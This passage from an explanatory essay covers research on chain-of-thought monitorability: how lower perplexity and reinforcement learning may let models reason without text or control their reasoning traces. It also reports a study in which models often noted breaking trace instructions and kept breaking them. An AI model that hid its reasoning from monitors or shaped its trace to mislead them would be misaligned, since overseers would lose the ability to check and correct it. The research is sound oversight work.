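In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at the causes more generally. It estimates how hard a model is to monitor by measuring how well the model reasons without text and how well it controls its reasoning trace. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improve reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

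*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that it gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big).$$

A model's perplexity is lower when it predicts text better. A model that gave every token in a text a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity plausibly helps with hidden reasoning because people often write down a result without the working, and a model has to do some of that working in a single pass to predict the result. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity and hidden reasoning ability are strongly correlated, and asks all frontier developers to publish measurements of both for their models.

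The pressure to leave reasoning unwritten comes from pretraining, before any judge compares outcomes. Frontier developers usually try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning trace, but this can't remove that pressure. There is then little reason to expect training on outcomes to bring the reasoning back into the text.

The finding about control is more surprising because evidence from eight months earlier suggested the opposite. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which paired a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning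 and with further training. The control of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, dropped more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

OpenAI concluded at the time that control over the trace was unlikely to be a major risk yet, and began to report it for every new frontier model. Those reports showed the jump with Astra six months later.

The two findings about reinforcement learning can both be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training only on mathematics doesn't reward a model for following odd instructions, so it may stop following them. Frontier models also train on many tasks that reward following instructions in the output, and feedback spillover could make their reasoning traces follow instructions too. This is speculation, but an experimenter could test it by training two copies of a model with the same reward for right answers and adding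 instructions about answer format for only one.

Trace length may also account for part of the difference. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes traces longer, and longer traces are harder to control, so some of OLMo-3's decline could come from length alone. Length can't explain the whole change in Astra, because OpenAI compared traces of similar length and still found nearly four times as much control in Astra as in Sol.
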